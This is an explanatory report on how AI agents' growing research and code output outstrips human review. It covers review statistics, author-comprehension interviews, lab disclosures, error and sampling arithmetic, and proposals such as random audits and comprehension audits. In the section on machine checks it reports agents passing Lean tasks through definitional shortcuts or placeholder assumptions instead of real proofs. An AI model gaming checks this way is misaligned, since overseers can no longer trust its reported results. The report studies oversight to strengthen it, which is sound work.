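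Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined pull requests from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early 2024 level on pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% on others. Together, these figures suggest that the total number of comments hardly changed, though this is a rough estimate because they cover different sets of contributors. AI-written code may also be wordier, so equally careful reviewers could leave fewer comments per line.

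People continued to review about 80% of requests that showed no signs of AI use. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for requests with such signs, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave each contributor equal weight. The share fell below 30% for accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of requests a quarter.

Other studies disagree about how closely people look at AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI were closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, although maintainers merged agents' requests faster. A long pull request can receive more comments in total but fewer per line, so this finding doesn't contradict the one by Bodkin and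 colleagues.

### Authors who could not explain their papers

Submissions to journals and conferences are growing too. NeurIPS received 9,467 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. Part of this growth predates capable research agents, and the field has expanded.

Submissions to the machine-learning journal TMLR tripled within a year, and single-author submissions rose 13-fold, according to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese press account of the journal's announcements. Editors rejected about 6% of submissions without sending them to reviewers in 2023, and they now reject about 53% this way, which reduces the reviewers' workload but adds to their own.

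In August 2026, Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief and a co-author of Luo and colleagues' study of research agents, tested whether authors understood what they had submitted. He picked ten papers that he would otherwise have rejected at once and invited their authors to talk. One withdrew the paper, one was too busy, and one missed the appointment. The other seven interviews went as follows:

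| Authors' answers | Papers |
|---|---|
| Answered every question | 1 |
| Explained the general idea but struggled with technical details | 3 |
| Could not answer basic questions | 3 |

One author couldn't find where the paper supported several key results claimed in its abstract. Another unintentionally described p-hacking while explaining an analysis. Two authors who had failed the basic questions later sent written answers, which a detection program rated as entirely AI-generated.

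Peer review assumes that authors have already checked their own work. If they haven't, the reviewer's reading is the first check. But understanding a paper doesn't guarantee that it is right. One author who answered every question had still made a major error in one of the main conclusions. Shah found the error while reading, and the author acknowledged it.

These ten papers can't show how common such authors are, because Shah chose them informally from submissions that already looked weak. The test took him 20 to 25 hours for eight papers, even with help from a language model. At that rate, interviewing authors about all 21,575 NeurIPS submissions would take at least 54,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work for one person.

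Shah and colleagues have since tried to automate the interview. Their program, greCAPTCHA, writes questions about a paper for its authors to answer under supervision. In a test with 31 researchers, it usually distinguished answers about a person's own paper from answers about an unfamiliar one. But it misjudged at least one in five genuine authors, which is too many for a journal to reject papers on this basis.

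### What AI laboratories disclose about checking

AI companies use agents to develop their next models, so they face the same shortage of reviewers. Their published figures are self-reported and cover how much agents produce more than how well people check that work.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase (Nolan, 2026). Human code review has become the bottleneck there, according to The Decoder and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company now runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed change (HotHardware, *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*).

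Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, said that one developer used Claude to rewrite a large program in another programming language in six days, a job he estimated would take a human team about a year (Fortune, 2026). Anyone reviewing the result line by line would have had to read about a year's worth of code produced in less than a week.

The Decoder connects the bottleneck with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share *p* of a process becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process speeds up by this factor:

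1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose human review takes 20% of a project's time and agents do everything else ten times as fast. The project then finishes 3.6 times as fast. Even if agents did everything else instantly, it would finish only 5 times as fast. A company that wants to go faster has to speed up review as well, by automating or skipping part of it.

Bodkin and colleagues cite a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, in which Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. In this category, Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all this without understanding the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how often agents succeed at research tasks of various lengths and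 how often people have to intervene.

The intervention rate comes closest to measuring human checking, but a person may intervene because they read the code and saw a mistake or because the program crashed. A low rate could mean either that the agent did well or that nobody looked. Bodkin and colleagues found no AI company that publishes a measure of whether its staff understand what agents produce, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named a level at which these figures would trigger limits. Individual accounts suggest that understanding is declining. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

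### Four times the output

In the base example for the escaped-error identity, 100 outputs contain 50 errors, reviewers find 30% of them, and 35 escape. If agents quadrupled the output and made errors at the same rate, the 400 outputs would contain 200 errors.

| | Errors present | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 outputs, people review all | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| 400 outputs, people review all | 200 | 60 | 140 |
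| 400 outputs, people review 100 | 200 | 15 | 185 |

The second row requires four times as many reviewer hours. The third row keeps the hours fixed, which is closer to what happened with careful review at the software company. Reviewers then catch the same share of the errors in what they read as before, but only 7.5% of all errors.

Reviewers could also skim all 400 outputs in the same number of hours. Skimming would be better if a reviewer with a quarter of the usual time still found more than 7.5% of the errors. Nobody has measured this for research papers, and the answer probably depends on the type of error. A reviewer who skims may notice an implausible score but won't find a wrong line of code.

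Keeping the number of escaped errors at 35 is hard. If output grows by a factor of *k*, reviewers would need this detection rate:

1 − 0.7 / k

To keep the total number of missed errors from rising, reviewers would have to catch 82.5% of errors if output quadrupled and 93% if it grew tenfold. Reviewers in the BMJ trials found about 30% of major errors. Alternatively, agents could make fewer errors. If output quadrupled and reviewers checked all of it, still catching 30% of errors, the error rate would have to fall from 0.5 per output to 0.125. If reviewer hours stayed fixed, so that only a quarter of outputs were checked, the rate would have to fall to about 0.095.

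A drop of that size may have occurred in mathematics. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a study in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and his colleagues used an OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to search for counterexamples to the main theorems of recent preprints, then had each counterexample verified and graded. The model flagged major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but only 1.5% of 137 papers from August and September 2026.

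Gehrunger thinks that some authors had already run an AI check and corrected what it found. He also mentions that models may have more trouble finding errors in AI-written arguments. The 1.5% rate is also based on only two of 137 papers, so the true rate could be as high as about 5%.

Even if authors did correct their papers, the fall exaggerates the improvement, because an AI check mainly removes the errors that a similar model would find later. Measuring how much the papers improved would require a different method, such as having experts read a random sample.

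### What a clean sample proves

Checking a sample takes far less time than checking everything, but a sample without errors proves less than it seems to. Suppose a share *p* of all outputs contains an error, and a reviewer who checks a flawed output has a chance *r* of noticing. Each randomly chosen output then has a chance *p* × *r* of being flagged. The chance that a reviewer checks *n* outputs and flags none is:

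(1 − p × r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n × p × r)

This falls to 5% when n × p × r is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the share of outputs with an error is therefore about:

3 / (n × r)

If a reviewer who catches half of flawed outputs checks 60 and flags none, the upper bound on the share that are flawed is 3 / (60 × 0.5), or 10%. If more than 10% were flawed, a review with no flags would occur less than 5% of the time. The table gives slightly more exact values, because this formula overstates the bound for small samples.

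| Outputs checked, none flagged | Reviewer notices every flawed output | Half | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% | 86% |
| 20 | 14% | 28% | 46% |
| 60 | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 3% |

Gusev and Bernal Neira report finding no major scientific error in the part of the agents' work they have checked, but they do not say how many items they checked. Suppose they checked ten of the 53 items, chosen at random, and would have noticed half of the flawed ones. Their result would then be compatible with major errors in about half of the items. To bound the share of items with major errors at 5%, they would need 120 checks that found none at the same detection rate, more than twice the number of items.

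The formula also assumes a random sample. If the two researchers began with the topics they know best, they may have been more likely to notice errors there, but the result would be weaker evidence about the other topics. They acknowledge that finding no error doesn't show that none remains, or what fraction of the unreviewed material is sound.

The detection rate *r* is the hardest number to obtain, and a reviewer who overestimates it will place too much trust in a sample where they found no errors. For example, an expert who read the agents' first report on certified bounds without testing its faulty certificate checker would probably have flagged nothing. Planting known errors in some of the sampled outputs would give an estimate of *r*.

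Sampling has a great advantage when output grows, because the bound on the error rate depends on how many outputs the reviewer checks and barely on the size of a large collection. If a reviewer checks sixty papers and finds no errors, that supports the same 10% bound whether the collection has 1,000 papers or 100,000.

### Five ways to ration review

Because reviewers can't check everything, someone has to decide which outputs they check or how many they receive. The table applies five approaches to the example with 400 outputs, 200 errors and enough reviewer time to check 100 outputs.

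| Approach | Assumption | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Review by consequence | The 50 most important outputs get two reviews each | 187, of which 12 are in those 50 |
| Random audits | Reviewers check 100 outputs chosen at random | 185 |
| Limits on submissions | 100 outputs reach the journal | 35 in the journal, 150 elsewhere |
| Acceptance on machine checks | Half of the outputs qualify, and the checks catch 90% of their errors | 95 |
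| Slower production | Agents produce only 100 outputs | 35 |

**Review by consequence** concentrates on outputs where an error would do the most damage. In the example, it leaves slightly more errors overall than random checking does, because the second review of an output finds fewer errors than the first. But the 50 most important outputs have 12 errors, compared with 23 under random checking. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that some software teams already have people review only the changes they judge risky. It is hard to know in advance which results will matter. A minor measurement may later become the basis of a safety assessment, and by then people may have forgotten that it was never checked.

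Random audits find few errors directly but estimate how many there are. Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts check a random sample of the claims that agent reviewers accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. A field could then stop requiring human review for one kind of result and reinstate it if a later audit found too many errors. Audits reduce the number of errors that get past review only if they have consequences, for example if the whole batch is sent back when its sample contains too many errors.

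**Limits on submissions** make authors choose which papers to submit. Since July 2026, TMLR has allowed two submissions a year from someone who submits only single-author papers, and nine from someone whose papers all have nine authors. Active reviewers get twice the usual quota. At two a year, a single author would need more than 22 years to submit 45 papers. Limits protect reviewers' time, but the remaining papers can still appear as preprints or in other journals. Limits could also favor unreliable results, because an author who picks the two most impressive results out of 45 may pick the two that benefited most from luck or from an error.

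The preprint server arXiv announced in May 2026 that it would ban authors for a year if a submission contained clear evidence that they had not checked a model's output, such as an invented reference. The policy encourages authors to check, but mainly for errors that leave clear evidence.

**Acceptance on machine checks** needs almost no reviewer hours, so it grows most easily with output. It suits formal proofs, and it can confirm that code reproduces a paper's numbers. The 90% in the table is optimistic for anything else, and even formal proofs need precautions. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a group of agents in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed through a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof. In another study they cite, an audit rejected 19 of 44 accepted proofs because they contained a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Lean can list every assumption a proof relies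 on, which exposes the placeholders but not the shortcuts.

**Slower production** keeps the original ratio of reviewers to output. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world would benefit from being able "to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. A single laboratory can also slow down by using only results that its staff have reviewed, though it then gives up some useful results and may fall behind competitors. Gusev and Bernal Neira doubt that anyone can slow research as a whole, because anyone with a subscription can run agents. But this argument is weaker for the largest AI projects, which need computing power that few organisations have.

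A laboratory could combine these approaches by accepting formal proofs that pass machine checks, giving its safety assessments several human reviews, and auditing a random sample of everything else. Slowing down remains attractive where errors are dangerous, because it is the only one of the five approaches in the table that keeps the total at 35 without assuming that anyone gets better at finding errors.

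### Human signatures and AI reviewers

All these approaches leave some role for human approval, but critics doubt it will mean much. When a result took months to produce, the person who signed it usually understood it. Now a person can sign far more than they have read, and Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that "from the outside a signature looks the same as a review". If careers came to depend on the number of reviews completed, people would have a reason to approve work without reading it. Bodkin and colleagues go further and call approval without understanding meaningless.

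The evidence partly supports them. At the software company, approvals without comments nearly tripled, and three of the seven authors Shah interviewed couldn't explain papers with their names on them. But a reviewer may also approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong.

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test understanding directly through comprehension audits, in which independent experts select a piece of research and question the people responsible for it at short notice, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The staff may not use AI to answer. If nobody on the team can explain an important part, the company has to pause any release that depends on it until someone can. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checked automated advice more carefully when they felt accountable, so the prospect of an audit might itself improve review.

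They calculate that if a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. This assumes that auditors recognise every failure; if they recognised only half, they would need 35 audits for the same chance. No laboratory has tried the method yet. Its main limitation is evident in Shah's interviews, where the author who understood the paper best had still made a major error.

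The more optimistic view is that AI reviewers will take over most of the reviewing. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's runs, an agent with no memory of the work reviewed each result. Agents found all the errors the two researchers know of, including the major ones, through these reviews or other checks, before any person had looked. Gusev and Bernal Neira see no reason in principle why agents can't review as well as people, and expect that in some theoretical fields they already do or soon will.

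Better AI review would help a lot in the example. Suppose an AI reviewer checks all 400 outputs and finds 71% of the errors, as the best system in Litvak's test did, while people still read 100. If the AI reviewer and the people miss errors independently, the number of missed errors falls from 185 to about 54. That is still more than 35, and assuming independence is optimistic.

How much work an AI reviewer saves depends on who judges its comments. If people do, their workload grows, because judging the comments of the best system in Litvak's test would take about four times as long as a review in the BMJ training trial. The workload falls only if AI reviewers raise far fewer false alarms, or if other agents judge the comments and make the corrections, as in Gusev and Bernal Neira's runs. In the second case, agents do the research, the review and the corrections, so an error that all of them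 overlook reaches the final draft. Gusev and Bernal Neira didn't have people review the same material independently, so the number of such errors in their runs is unknown.
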